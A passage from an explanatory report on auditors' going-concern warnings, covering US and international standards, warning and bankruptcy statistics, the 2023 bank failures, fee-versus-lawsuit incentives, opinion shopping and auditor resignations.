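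Formally, this made the warning milder, since a doubt that had once qualified the opinion now left it clean. But a companion standard from the AICPA (1988) made auditors give the warning in more cases, and substantial doubt about a company's survival was now enough to require it. Under the previous standard, from 1981, auditors had to consider survival only if they came across information that called it into question. Even then, as Ryu and Clifton explain, substantial doubt did not always change the report, because the auditor also had to be uncertain about the amounts or classification of the company's assets and debts. If the hearing-aid company could have sold its equipment for the full $40 million, its auditor might have had no reason to qualify the opinion, however soon the cash was going to run out.

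In July 1990 the AICPA proposed requiring auditors to use the words "substantial doubt" and "going concern", presumably because some were describing a client's troubles without them. That requirement is now in AS 2415. The PCAOB adopted the AICPA's standards in 2003 as a temporary measure and has kept this one substantially unchanged.

### The new international standard

International auditors will soon go further under a revised ISA 570, which the IAASB (2025) released in April 2025 in response to company failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so for most companies with calendar fiscal years, the first reports under it will cover 2027 and appear in early 2028.

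The international equivalent of substantial doubt is a "material uncertainty" about events that may cast significant doubt on the company's survival. International standards now require auditors to design procedures to look for such events, whereas AS 2415 lets American auditors rely on their other work. Under the international standards, auditors must also identify the events before considering management's remedies, and may not favor evidence that supports management's view. If a company is counting on a lender or its owner for money, the auditor needs evidence that the lender or owner is willing and able to provide it.

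The biggest change is to reports on healthy companies. If there is no material uncertainty, the auditor must include a section headed "Going Concern" and state that

- management was right to use the going-concern assumption;
- the auditor has not identified a material uncertainty;
- these conclusions rest on evidence up to the date of the report and do not guarantee survival.

The auditor reports a material uncertainty under the heading "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern". The opinion stays clean if the notes disclose the problem adequately. The auditor leaves out both sections when disclaiming an opinion, or when giving an adverse opinion because the going-concern assumption is wrong.

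In a close call, where management needed significant judgment to conclude that there was no material uncertainty, the auditor of a company with listed shares must also describe how they evaluated management's assessment and refer to any related note. The IAASB's staff give the example of a company with falling demand whose turnaround plan is showing some success. If the hearing-aid company were listed and its bank signed a larger loan a week before publication, its audit report under AS 2415 could look the same as that of a company with plenty of cash. Under ISA 570, investors would probably learn that it had been a close call.

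Readers will probably come to ignore the new statements in healthy companies' reports as boilerplate, but the statements may still affect auditors. An auditor who leaves out the warning to please a struggling client must now sign a statement that there is no material uncertainty. If the company then fails, investors and regulators can ask what evidence supported that statement.

### The PCAOB's plans

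In 2025, PCAOB staff were developing a proposal to revise AS 2415, partly because investors doubted that auditors' warnings were effective. The board's new leaders then dropped almost all pending projects, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May. In August the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, asked the PCAOB to prioritize going concern, among other subjects, in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026).

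The project is back on the agenda. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, the staff are considering "targeted amendments" that would better coordinate the auditor's duties with management's, and possibly align AS 2415 with the new ISA 570. In late November 2026 they were still evaluating comments and developing a project plan, and the agenda gave no date for a proposal.

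## Counts of negative opinions and comparison with later bankruptcies

Auditors of US public companies give a going-concern warning, meaning that the company may fail, in about one in five annual reports. They give adverse opinions on internal control less often and almost never publish a qualified or adverse opinion on the accounts themselves. Most companies that receive a going-concern warning do not go bankrupt within a year, and many companies that do go bankrupt received no warning.

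### How often auditors warn that a company may fail

The most recent figures come from Ideagen, a software company that owns Audit Analytics, a database of SEC filings. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions* covers more than 6,700 annual reports for fiscal 2025. Of these, 19.6%, or roughly 1,300, carried a going-concern warning. The rate has fallen since the pandemic.

Auditors give nearly all of these warnings to small companies. The rate was 36% among smaller filers and 0.3% among "large accelerated filers", the SEC's class for companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $700 million. A small company was therefore about 120 times as likely to receive a warning. Accounting Today reported a ratio of about 80 to 1 for the period since 2006.

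Small companies are more fragile. Many have never made a profit and depend on selling more shares each year. Life sciences companies, which may spend for years on a drug before they have anything to sell, have the highest warning rate of any industry. But the gap in warning rates between small and large companies would also appear if auditors were reluctant to upset the clients who pay the largest fees. The rates are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because nobody knows how many large companies deserved a warning and did not get one.

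Over 70% of the warnings for fiscal 2025 went to companies that had also received one the year before, so investors learned of a new doubt in fewer than 400 cases.

Carson, Fargher and colleagues (2013) found a similar overall rate for earlier years in *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*. Auditors gave going-concern warnings in 14,055 of the 88,359 company-years they examined from 2000 to 2010, or 15.9%. A company-year is one company's accounts for one year, so a company that filed throughout the period counts eleven times.

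Auditors seldom use a critical audit matter, the commentary on difficult judgments, to explain how they reached a going-concern warning, though it is the natural place to do so. In *The mystery of the missing going concern critical audit matters*, Ideagen's researchers looked at 8,044 going-concern opinions from 2020 to 2024 and found a related critical audit matter in only 6.5% of them. In fiscal 2024, 111 opinions had one, or 7.7% of that year's total.

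Ideagen suggests several possible reasons. Auditors may think the warning paragraph already covers the subject, or they may instead write about the debt causing the trouble. Some may reason that the doubt did not arise from the audit, since the board already knew the company was short of cash. The PCAOB also exempts emerging growth companies from the requirement, and many of those are small.

In fiscal 2024, auditors also reported 50 critical audit matters about going concern in reports that carried no going-concern warning. These were presumably close calls, the kind that the revised ISA 570 will require auditors of listed companies to describe.

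### Why totals for the same year differ

Published counts of going-concern opinions for fiscal 2008, the peak year, range from 1,460 (Carson and colleagues) to 3,358 (Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns*, 2021). Accounting Today gives 2,853, from a later report based on the same database as *Going Concerns*.

Much of the difference probably comes from which organisations each count includes. Audit Analytics' 2021 report counted 12,220 opinions for fiscal 2018, including those on investment funds, trusts, foreign companies and companies that had only just applied to sell shares to the public. It left out subsidiaries without their own traded shares if the parent company had also received a warning. Carson and colleagues covered about 8,000 companies a year, and Ideagen's newest figures cover only annual reports.

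The choice of denominator can reverse an apparent trend. Audit Analytics estimated that auditors gave 1,782 warnings for fiscal 2019, or 15.2% of all opinions. Ideagen's rate for fiscal 2025 was higher, at 19.6%, but that was 19.6% of 6,700 reports, or only about 1,300 warnings. The two rates describe different populations, so comparing them is a poor way to judge whether auditors became more willing to warn.

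An early count also makes auditors look more lenient than they were, because troubled companies tend to file late. By mid-November 2019, the SEC had received 98.4% of all the audit opinions it would eventually get for fiscal 2018, but only 94.6% of the going-concern opinions and 89.8% of the new ones.

### Negative opinions on the accounts and on internal control

Auditors rarely publish opinions that the SEC rejects, but often publish those it accepts. The first row of this table uses the study that Treasury & Risk reported in 2011. The second uses Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023), a yearly review named after the section of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act that requires reports on internal control.

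| Negative opinion | Does the SEC ordinarily accept it? | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified opinion, adverse opinion or disclaimer on the accounts | No | 32 of about 86,000 audit reports | 0.04% |
| Adverse opinion on internal control | Yes | 257 of about 3,400 auditors' opinions, fiscal 2022 | 7.6% |
| Going-concern opinion | Yes | About 1,300 of 6,700 annual reports, fiscal 2025 | 19.6% |

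Clients chose and paid the auditors in all three rows, so payment by the client does not in itself stop auditors from publishing bad news. The SEC's policy probably accounts for much of the gap between the first row and the others. Some problems are also easier for management to fix than others. A company can correct a misstatement before it files, but changing the accounts doesn't fix a shortage of cash.

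In 2004, the first year auditors were required to give opinions on internal control, they gave 450 adverse ones, a rate of 15.8%. The rate fell to 3.5% in 2010 and rose to 7.6% by 2022. The early decline may have occurred because companies repaired their controls or because auditors became easier to satisfy.

These figures also change as late reports arrive. The sixteen-year edition of Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* put the rate for 2019 at 6.3%, the seventeen-year edition at 6.9% and the nineteen-year edition at 6.8%.

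Smaller companies, whose managers assess the controls without an auditor's opinion, reported ineffective controls in 39.9% of cases in fiscal 2022. The companies differ too much for a comparison with the auditors' 7.6% to show that auditors overlook weaknesses that managers admit. Of the small companies that reported ineffective controls, 70% cited a lack of trained accounting staff, and 61% said they had too few people to separate duties such as making payments and recording them. Large companies can address both problems by hiring more accountants. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* shows a similar gap for fiscal 2025, with adverse rates of 3.8% among large accelerated filers and 37.3% among non-accelerated filers, most of which need no auditor's opinion on controls.

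A change in the rules can change the counts even if controls and auditors stay the same. Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) are shell companies that raise money from the public to buy a private business. After the SEC issued guidance in April 2021, the rate of adverse reports rose above 70% for most groups of SPACs. Many SPACs have since stopped filing, which, according to Ideagen, explains about a third of the recent decline in adverse reports.

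The SEC has proposed a larger change. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would raise the size at which a company becomes a large accelerated filer and treat nearly all other companies as non-accelerated filers. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's opinion on controls would become exempt. The number of adverse opinions would probably fall by more than 60%, because the exempt companies would be the smaller ones, which more often have weaknesses.

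### What happened to companies after a warning

Carson and colleagues compared the 14,055 going-concern warnings in their sample with bankruptcies over the following year. Auditors had given a warning before 60.1% of the 396 bankruptcies. The rest of the table follows from these three figures.

| Audit report | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt within a year | Total | Share bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
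| Warning | 238 | 13,817 | 14,055 | 1.7% |
| No warning | 158 | 74,146 | 74,304 | 0.2% |
| All | 396 | 87,963 | 88,359 | 0.4% |

A company with a warning was about eight times as likely to go bankrupt as a company without one, so the warnings had predictive value. But auditors gave about 59 warnings for every bankruptcy they anticipated, and they gave no warning before another 158 bankruptcies.

Researchers count a false alarm, or Type I error, when a company survives after a warning, and a missed failure, or Type II error, when a company fails without one. Each error rate depends on the denominator, so critics and defenders of auditors can quote different figures from the same table. False alarms made up 98.3% of all warnings, but only 15.7% of the companies that avoided bankruptcy had received a warning. Auditors missed 39.9% of the bankruptcies, but only 0.2% of the reports without a warning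 preceded a bankruptcy.

The rate of false alarms makes auditors look less accurate than they are, because bankruptcy is rare. If auditors had issued the same number of warnings and caught all 396 bankruptcies, 97.2% of the warnings would still have been false alarms. To lower that rate much further, they would have to issue far fewer warnings and risk missing more bankruptcies.

A false alarm can still have been the right opinion when the auditor gave it. If the hearing-aid company's bank signs the loan in April and the company survives, researchers will count a Type I error, even though the doubt was real when the auditor reported it in March.

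Bankruptcy within a year is also a narrow definition of failure. A company can close without going to court, sell itself cheaply, or stop reporting to the SEC. Audit Analytics checked the next year's filings for the 1,785 companies that received warnings for fiscal 2018.

| Position for fiscal 2019, as of November 2020 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received another warning | 1,224 | 69% |
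| Received an opinion without a warning | 148 | 8% |
| Had filed no audit opinion | 413 | 23% |

Some of the 413 were only late. Audit Analytics classified 310 companies as having gone private, gone out of business or stopped reporting. That is 17% of the companies with warnings, ten times the bankruptcy rate that Carson and colleagues found in the earlier period. Not all of these companies failed, since a business can prosper after going private. But only 8% of the companies with warnings had resolved the auditor's doubts a year later, so the 98.3% survival rate does not show that nearly all the warnings were needless.

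The number of warnings can fall without companies becoming healthier. In the same data, the total for fiscal 2019 was the lowest in twenty years, but few companies had recovered. Audit Analytics attributed the drop to companies leaving the population.

### First-time warnings

*Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) covers 2,921 companies that received their first going-concern warning between 1999 and 2015. Within a year, 16.8% of them entered bankruptcy, about ten times the 1.7% in Carson and colleagues' sample.

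Part of the difference comes from leaving out repeat warnings. A company that receives a warning five years in a row and never goes bankrupt adds five false alarms to Carson and colleagues' count, but only one to a count of first-time warnings. Companies that have already survived a year or two of warnings may also be better at operating with little cash.

This cannot explain the whole gap, though. Audit Analytics estimated that about 29% of warnings in fiscal 2019 were new. If the share was similar between 2000 and 2010, about 4,100 of the 14,055 warnings were new. Even if all 238 companies that went bankrupt after a warning had received a new one, the bankruptcy rate for new warnings would be only about 6%. The two studies must also differ in the companies they include or in how they identify bankruptcies, so neither 1.7% nor 16.8% is a general failure rate for companies with warnings.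 The 2020 study does not cover every first-time warning, since Audit Analytics counted 1,169 new ones for 2007 alone.

In the 2020 study, auditors cited poor profitability in 81% of the warnings and a shortage of cash or similar liquidity problems in 56%. Among clients of the largest accounting firms, bankruptcy was more likely when the auditor cited profitability. Among clients of smaller firms, it was more likely when the auditor cited liquidity or excessive debt. These results allow for the client's size and estimated risk of bankruptcy, so a reader can learn something from the auditor's reasons that is not apparent from the financial figures alone.

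### Whether more warnings would be better

*There's No Place Like Home* (Blay, Moon and Paterson, 2016) reports a case where a greater willingness to give going-concern opinions does not indicate greater independence. Many researchers treat it as a sign of independence because an auditor who fears losing the client should be slower to warn.

Researchers interviewed partners and managers at accounting firms. Nearly all knew about going-concern opinions that other public companies in their area had received, and those outside the four largest firms were more likely to consider those opinions relevant to their own decisions. The researchers then analysed 22,862 audit reports on financially distressed companies from 2001 to 2011. They measured how often auditors in each state gave first-time going-concern opinions in one year, and tested whether that rate predicted the decisions of smaller accounting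 firms in the state the next year.

A typical increase in the state's rate (one standard deviation) went with a nearly 6% increase in the likelihood of a warning, after adjusting for each client's finances and the state's economy. False alarms increased, and missed failures did not fall. If the local rate had reflected real economic trouble, the additional warnings should have caught more failures. Blay and colleagues think auditors may have given too much weight to recent cases they remembered, although the study's design cannot fully exclude economic explanations.

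A going-concern warning does not necessarily show that an auditor is independent. A company that is about to fail will not pay many more audit fees, so its auditor has little income to protect by staying silent. A warning about such a company is therefore weaker evidence of independence than a warning about a large one that could remain a client for decades.

The best rate of warnings depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a missed failure costs investors and lenders M, which a warning would have saved them, and a false alarm costs F, perhaps because the company pays more for credit. The 14,055 warnings in Carson and colleagues' sample did more good than harm only if 238 × M exceeded 13,817 × F, so a missed failure had to cost at least 58 times as much as a false alarm. At the 16.8% failure rate in the 2020 study, it would have to cost only about five times as much.

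The calculation is crude. It ignores failures that never reach a bankruptcy court, and few warnings would save investors the entire loss. It also treats all warnings as equally likely to prove right, although an auditor who adopts a lower threshold adds warnings about safer companies, which are less likely to fail. But it shows why nobody can determine the right rate from the counts. A lender with a large unsecured loan might want a warning at a 2% risk of failure, while the company's employees and suppliers might prefer the auditor to wait until the risk is much higher. AS 2415 does not set the threshold, because it attaches no probability to "substantial doubt".

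Counts of warnings also leave out what the auditor achieved before the report, just as counts of qualified opinions leave out corrected misstatements. If the prospect of a warning leads the hearing-aid company's managers to offer the bank better terms and get the loan signed in time, the report will look the same as if the bank had refused and the auditor had given in and omitted the warning. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only if the company later failed.

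### The US bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within two months in spring 2023. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had given all three clean opinions on their financial statements and internal control, with no going-concern warning. The fullest account is *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), which the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote after reviewing more than 400,000 pages of documents.

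| Bank | Days from audit opinion to failure | KPMG's time as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 14 | 28 years |
| Signature Bank | 11 | 21 years |
| First Republic Bank | 62 | 31 of 34 years |

KPMG billed nearly $20 million for the three final audits.

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, older bonds lose market value because new ones pay more. If a bank intends to hold bonds until they are repaid, accounting rules let it record them at roughly what it paid, with the market value shown in the notes. By the time of the audit, some of its long-term assets had lost about $15 billion in value. KPMG maintained that the loss would reverse over time and did not affect cash flows. That would have been true if the bank had been able to wait, but on March 8, 2023 it announced it was raising emergency capital, and within two days depositors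 tried to withdraw more than $140 billion.

The day before it finished its audit of Silicon Valley Bank, KPMG completed a checklist of 64 possible threats to the bank's survival and initially concluded that none applied, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025). Senate staff identified at least six that did apply and that KPMG knew about. KPMG disputes most of this but conceded that it should have noted the steep fall in the bank's share price, an omission it called a "documentation error".

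At Signature Bank, the staff criticised KPMG's handling of a whistleblower's allegation of widespread mortgage fraud, which could have affected the bank's estimate of its losses on loans. KPMG did not investigate the allegation independently and relied on an oral summary from the bank's law firm.

KPMG stands by its audits. The Irish Times' *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023) reports that after the first two failures, the firm's US chief executive, Paul Knopp, said it had considered all the facts available when it signed. He blamed "market-driven events" in the days after that. The lead audit partners told the Senate staff that judging whether a client's business strategy was risky, or even reckless, was not their job. Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB member, similarly told Bloomberg that a clean opinion does not mean that the company is stable. The Senate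 staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards.

Auditors also have a reason to hesitate before issuing a going-concern warning about a bank, because the warning could cause the failure it describes. A manufacturer can often keep operating for months after a warning, but a bank's depositors can withdraw their money the same day. Jim Cox, a law professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg that going-concern reporting in general was probably the main area where auditors "show the total lack of a spine". He suggested that auditors list the factors that support a company's survival and the weaknesses that could undermine it. For a bank, such a list might be easier to publish than a bare warning.

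The failures are weak evidence that fees influenced KPMG. Bank regulators, whom the banks could not dismiss, had also been slow to act, and KPMG says they had rated all three banks as unlikely to fail. The empty checklist is more damaging because it suggests that KPMG carried out the going-concern assessment carelessly, even given what it knew at the time. It is harder to establish whether the wish to keep a client contributed. The Senate staff found that while Silicon Valley Bank's directors were considering bids for a new auditor, KPMG's chief operating officer turned up unannounced at one of their closed meetings. The visit suggests that KPMG was anxious to keep the account, but not that this changed its opinion.

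## Studies of what a negative opinion costs the auditor and the client

Auditors may lose a client if they give a negative opinion, or be sued if they stay silent and the company fails. Accounting researchers have studied this choice mostly through going-concern warnings, since US companies rarely publish other negative opinions on their accounts. They have found that companies change auditors more often after a warning, but there is much less evidence that auditors withhold warnings to protect their fees.

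### The trade-off between fees and lawsuits

In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo set out the standard theory of how accounting firms price audits for new clients. She assumed that the first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the audit team has to learn how the company works. In her theory, firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first audit will cost them and recover the loss from later fees. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarize and criticize the theory in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

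Suppose the first audit costs $700,000, each later one costs $400,000, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. Ignoring interest, the auditor breaks even at a fee of $460,000 a year, losing $240,000 in the first year and earning $60,000 in each of the next four. If the client leaves after one year, the auditor never recovers the loss. The client therefore has bargaining power, even though competition has left the auditor no profit over the five years.

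An auditor who gives in to one client also risks losing others if the public finds out. DeAngelo treated the future profits from those other clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught. A large accounting firm has more to forfeit, so it should be more independent than a small one. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year.

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from the client in future years, and d the extra chance of losing the client because of a warning. Let L be the cost of lawsuits and lost reputation if the auditor is blamed for staying silent, and q the extra chance of that happening because of the silence. An auditor who cares only about money will give a justified warning if

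q × L > d × V.

The figures below are invented.

| | Small client | Dominant client |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit from the client (V) | $200,000 | $40 million |
| Extra chance of losing the client (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost of warning (d × V) | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Lawsuits and lost reputation (L) | $5 million | $150 million |
| Extra chance of that loss (q) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected cost of silence (q × L) | $100,000 | $3 million |
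| Cheaper choice | Warn | Stay silent |

The auditor stays silent about the dominant client because its future profit is 200 times the small client's, while the potential loss is only 30 times as large. If L were above $200 million, a warning would cost the auditor less than silence. The theory therefore does not predict whether auditors will treat large clients more leniently, because that depends on whether fees or potential losses grow faster with client size.

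The decision to warn also depends on who bears each cost. If L is $250 million, the expected cost is $5 million for silence and $4 million for a warning, so the accounting firm as a whole should prefer to warn. But suppose the partners in the local office would bear all of the lost profit and only a fifth of the other losses. Their expected cost would be $1 million for silence and still $4 million for a warning, so they would lose less by staying silent.

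V is small and q is large for a company that is about to fail, so studies of going-concern warnings examine cases where auditors have a fairly weak temptation to stay silent. An auditor who does well in those cases might still give in to a profitable client in a dispute about an accounting estimate.

### Losing the client

Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama found in 1998 that companies that survived after a going-concern warning were significantly more likely to change auditors. Geiger, Gold and Wallage, who reviewed 172 later papers in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, cite this as one of the main costs of a warning. An Australian study, *Costs associated with going-concern-modified audit opinions*, also found that companies given a first-time warning between 1994 and 1997 switched auditors more often than similarly distressed companies with clean opinions.

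*Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,795 company-years from 2004 to 2015, all from US companies that were losing money and had more short-term debts than short-term assets. The company had a new auditor in 8.3% of cases. The averages and correlation reported in the paper imply that about 17% of companies with a warning the previous year changed auditors, compared with between 5% and 6% of the others.

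That difference of about 11 percentage points is close to the invented 10% in the table, but the warnings probably don't cause all of it. Small companies receive more warnings and change auditors more often. Some of the auditors may have left by choice, although Desai and colleagues got the same results on opinion shopping (discussed below) when they counted only dismissals.

Directors can protect an auditor from managers who resent a going-concern warning. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied new warnings that the six largest accounting firms gave between 1988 and 1999. Audit committees were better at protecting the auditor from dismissal when their members were more independent of the company, had more experience of corporate governance and owned less of its stock. Independent directors may have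 less reason than managers to take a warning as a judgment of their own performance.

A later study, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, found no significant link between the committee's accounting expertise and auditor dismissals after a warning. This does not directly contradict Carcello and Neal, whose finding was about the committee's independence from management.

An auditor's candor may also put off other companies. Cowle and Rowe's *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (2022) found that audit offices that reported more material weaknesses in clients' internal controls grew more slowly afterwards. DeAngelo's theory assumes that other clients would punish an auditor for being lenient. If some of them punish strictness instead, the prospect of losing other clients' fees gives the auditor less reason to be candid.

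### Fees and the willingness to warn

Dismissals show that warnings are costly to auditors, but they don't show whether auditors issue fewer warnings as a result. To find out, researchers have looked at whether auditors warn their most valuable clients less often than other clients in similar financial trouble.

*Does Size Matter* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) made the comparison within the local offices of what were then the five largest accounting firms. No client accounted for even 0.2% of the total sales of its accounting firm's clients, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the total for its local office. If partners' pay depends on their own clients, losing one could hurt them badly. From 6,747 companies in fiscal 1996, Reynolds and Francis selected 2,439 with losses or negative operating cash flow. Auditors had given warnings to 224 of these (9.2%).

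After adjusting for financial distress, absolute size and other factors, they found that an office was more likely to issue a warning to clients that mattered more to it. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their dependence on fees. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC when the agency was considering limits on consulting by auditors. He wrote in his letter that there was "no evidence" that dependence on large clients made auditors more lenient.

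The result is evidence against the simplest version of the fee argument, but the measure of a client's importance is rough. Reynolds and Francis divided the logarithm of the client's sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's public clients. Logarithms shrink differences in size, so with sales measured in dollars, a company selling $10 billion a year counts only about 1.4 times as much as one selling $10 million. A high score may therefore mean that an office has few public clients rather than that one client dominates it. The study also left out smaller accounting firms, where DeAngelo's theory predicts the most trouble.

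In 2002, soon after the SEC began requiring companies to disclose their auditors' fees, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam used the actual figures to study financially distressed companies. They found no significant link between an auditor's fees for consulting and other non-audit services and its willingness to give a going-concern warning. Total fees and audit fees made no significant difference either. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue that the methods used in the wider body of research were biased against showing any benefit from rules on non-audit services, and they report stronger evidence that dependence on fees for those services matters.

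Any study of this kind has trouble separating the effect of the fee from the effect of the client's condition. A company in financial trouble takes longer to audit, so its auditor may charge more. The auditor may also be more likely to warn that the company could fail. If high fees make auditors a little more lenient, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible link between fees and warnings.

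Researchers have also tested the other side of the inequality. In 2000 the SEC argued that auditors had faced a smaller threat of lawsuits since 1994 and that this might be changing their behavior. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* examines 1,871 financially stressed companies. It adjusts for financial stress, size and default, and finds that auditors were less likely to give warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less likely in 1999–2000. The model predicts this when L or q falls. But the economic boom of the late 1990s could also have made auditors more optimistic about companies with the same figures.

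### Shopping for a better opinion

Opinion shopping means choosing an auditor to get a more favorable opinion. Early researchers looked for it by comparing companies that changed auditors with companies that did not. Chow and Rice found in 1982 that companies that switched after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another one than companies that kept their auditor.

Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, argued in 2000 that this comparison misses part of the shopping. A company may ask around, conclude that a new auditor would be no easier, and keep the one it has. What matters is the opinion it would have received if it had made the opposite choice, which nobody can observe. Lennox estimated it in three steps:

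1. Use data on many companies to model how the chance of a warning depends on finances, last year's opinion and whether the company changed auditors.
2. Use the model to make two predictions for each company, one assuming it switches and one assuming it stays.
3. Test whether companies tend to make the choice with the lower predicted chance of a warning.

Suppose the model predicts that the hearing-aid company has an 80% chance of a second warning if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it switches. Switching would then be consistent with opinion shopping. Staying would also be consistent with shopping if a company's predicted chance were 50% with its present auditor and 70% with a new one. Lennox applied the test to British companies and concluded that they successfully shopped for opinions.

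Desai and colleagues applied it to their US sample and reached the same conclusion. The evidence was stronger for companies that moved to smaller accounting firms than for those that moved to one of the four largest.

Their main test is weaker than it appears, however, because the gap between the two predictions adds nothing to it beyond whether the company had a warning the year before. They calculate the gap from the company's size, profitability, bankruptcy risk, type of auditor and previous opinion. When they test whether the gap predicts switching, they control for all of these except the previous opinion. Their own results confirm the problem, because replacing the gap with the earlier warning gives exactly the same fit and statistical significance. A version using probabilities instead of the model's raw scores gives similar results.

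The study shows that companies with a warning switch auditors more often, and that those that switch are less likely to receive another warning. Desai and colleagues think lenient new auditors are the more likely explanation, since changing auditors does not improve a company's finances. But a company that is already recovering may find it easier to attract a new auditor. An accounting firm might also refuse most companies with warnings and accept only those it expects to survive.

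The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a larger study by Chung, Choi and colleagues, who used 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 distressed US companies. They classified 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers.

| | Shoppers | Non-shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Received a going-concern warning | 16% | 28% |
| Received a clean opinion with no warning before bankruptcy (142 bankrupt companies) | 45% | 19% |

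A company counts as a shopper if the model predicted a lower chance of a warning from its choice to keep or change auditors, so the 57% may include companies that kept their auditor out of habit and weren't looking for a lenient one. This definition also partly accounts for the lower rate of warnings among shoppers. The bankruptcies are better evidence because every company in that comparison failed, though some may have looked healthier than others when the auditor signed.

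Misstatements are even more informative, because they are not used to define shopping. They were more common among shoppers that changed auditors, but not among those that kept their auditor. The researchers suggest that new auditors give way more easily because they have not yet recovered their start-up costs, as in DeAngelo's theory. They also think a company willing to pay the costs of switching probably badly wants a favorable opinion.

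*An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* uses a mathematical model to offer a different explanation. The current auditor knows whether a client is difficult or risky to audit, but a rival bidding for the work does not. Suppose an easy audit costs $400,000, a difficult one costs $600,000, and the rival offers $500,000 because it cannot tell them apart. The current auditor will match the offer for an easy client and let a difficult one go. The rival therefore mostly wins clients it has underpriced, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

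Auditors are also more likely to mistakenly approve a favorable report when the audit is difficult. Companies that switch would therefore pay less and receive better opinions even if none of them had shopped for one. Better opinions after a switch are thus not enough to prove opinion shopping, though this does not refute the evidence for it. *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* (Chou, Lin and Lin, 2025) adds that studies linking warnings to auditor changes often overlook opportunistic accounting by managers.

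*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* finds that companies also shop successfully for clean opinions on internal control, mainly where accounting firms compete strongly for clients. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* finds that US companies that moved between offices of the same accounting firm from 2000 to 2015 also obtained better going-concern opinions. But the successful shoppers tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms, and they reported higher-quality earnings than non-shoppers. Some of them may just have wanted an auditor who would not warn needlessly.

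### Whether a warning can cause a company to fail

Managers often argue that a going-concern warning will cause the failure it describes. The hearing-aid company's bank might read the warning and refuse the loan. Suppliers might then demand cash in advance, and the company would run out of money sooner than the auditor expected.

Parts of this chain are well supported. Desai and colleagues cite research showing that warnings lead to lower credit ratings, and other research suggesting that investors react more strongly when one of the largest accounting firms gives the warning. The American Accounting Association also lists difficulty raising new capital as a consequence. None of this shows how many companies fail because of a warning.

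The Australian study compared companies that had received a first warning with distressed companies that had not, and found no evidence that the warning increased the chance of failure.

Such a comparison can overstate or understate the harm a warning does. Auditors see draft loan agreements, internal forecasts and letters from lawyers, so a company with a warning may be in worse condition than its published figures suggest. It would then fail more often than its match even if the warning did no harm. This bias should have made warnings look more dangerous than they are, which makes the Australian result more convincing. But auditors may also avoid warning the companies that a warning would be most likely to destroy, such as banks, and a study of companies that did receive warnings would then miss the worst cases. A warning may also save some companies by forcing managers to cut costs or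 lenders to negotiate.

Auditors therefore have no good estimate of how much a warning will harm a particular client. The fear of causing the client to fail can seem like concern for its employees and shareholders, unlike the fear of losing a fee.

### Resigning instead of giving an opinion

An auditor can also resign. In the model, resigning gives up all future profit from the client, whereas a warning only puts that profit at risk. But resigning keeps the auditor from signing accounts that may later lead to a lawsuit. It makes the most sense when the auditor no longer trusts management, since nearly every audit relies to some extent on what managers say.

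A resignation is not an opinion, and readers may not learn what was wrong. SEC rules fill some of the gap. A US public company must report a change of auditor on Form 8-K, a public filing, within four business days. It must

- state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed;
- describe any negative opinion on its accounts in the past two years;
- disclose disagreements with the auditor in that period that were serious enough to affect the audit report if left unresolved, even if the two sides later settled them;
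- ask the former auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

When the company hires a new auditor, it must also disclose certain earlier consultations with that auditor about an accounting question or the opinion the auditor might give. This makes opinion shopping easier to detect. But the company does not have to give a reason for the change, and an auditor who leaves before a doubt becomes a disagreement may have little to report.

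Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four largest accounting firms, resigned in October 2024 as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centers. In July, EY had told Super Micro's audit committee that it had concerns about governance, transparency and internal control, and the board had appointed a special committee to investigate. According to Super Micro's Form 8-K, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on statements from management and the audit committee, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Super Micro's share price fell by about a third on the day the filing appeared.

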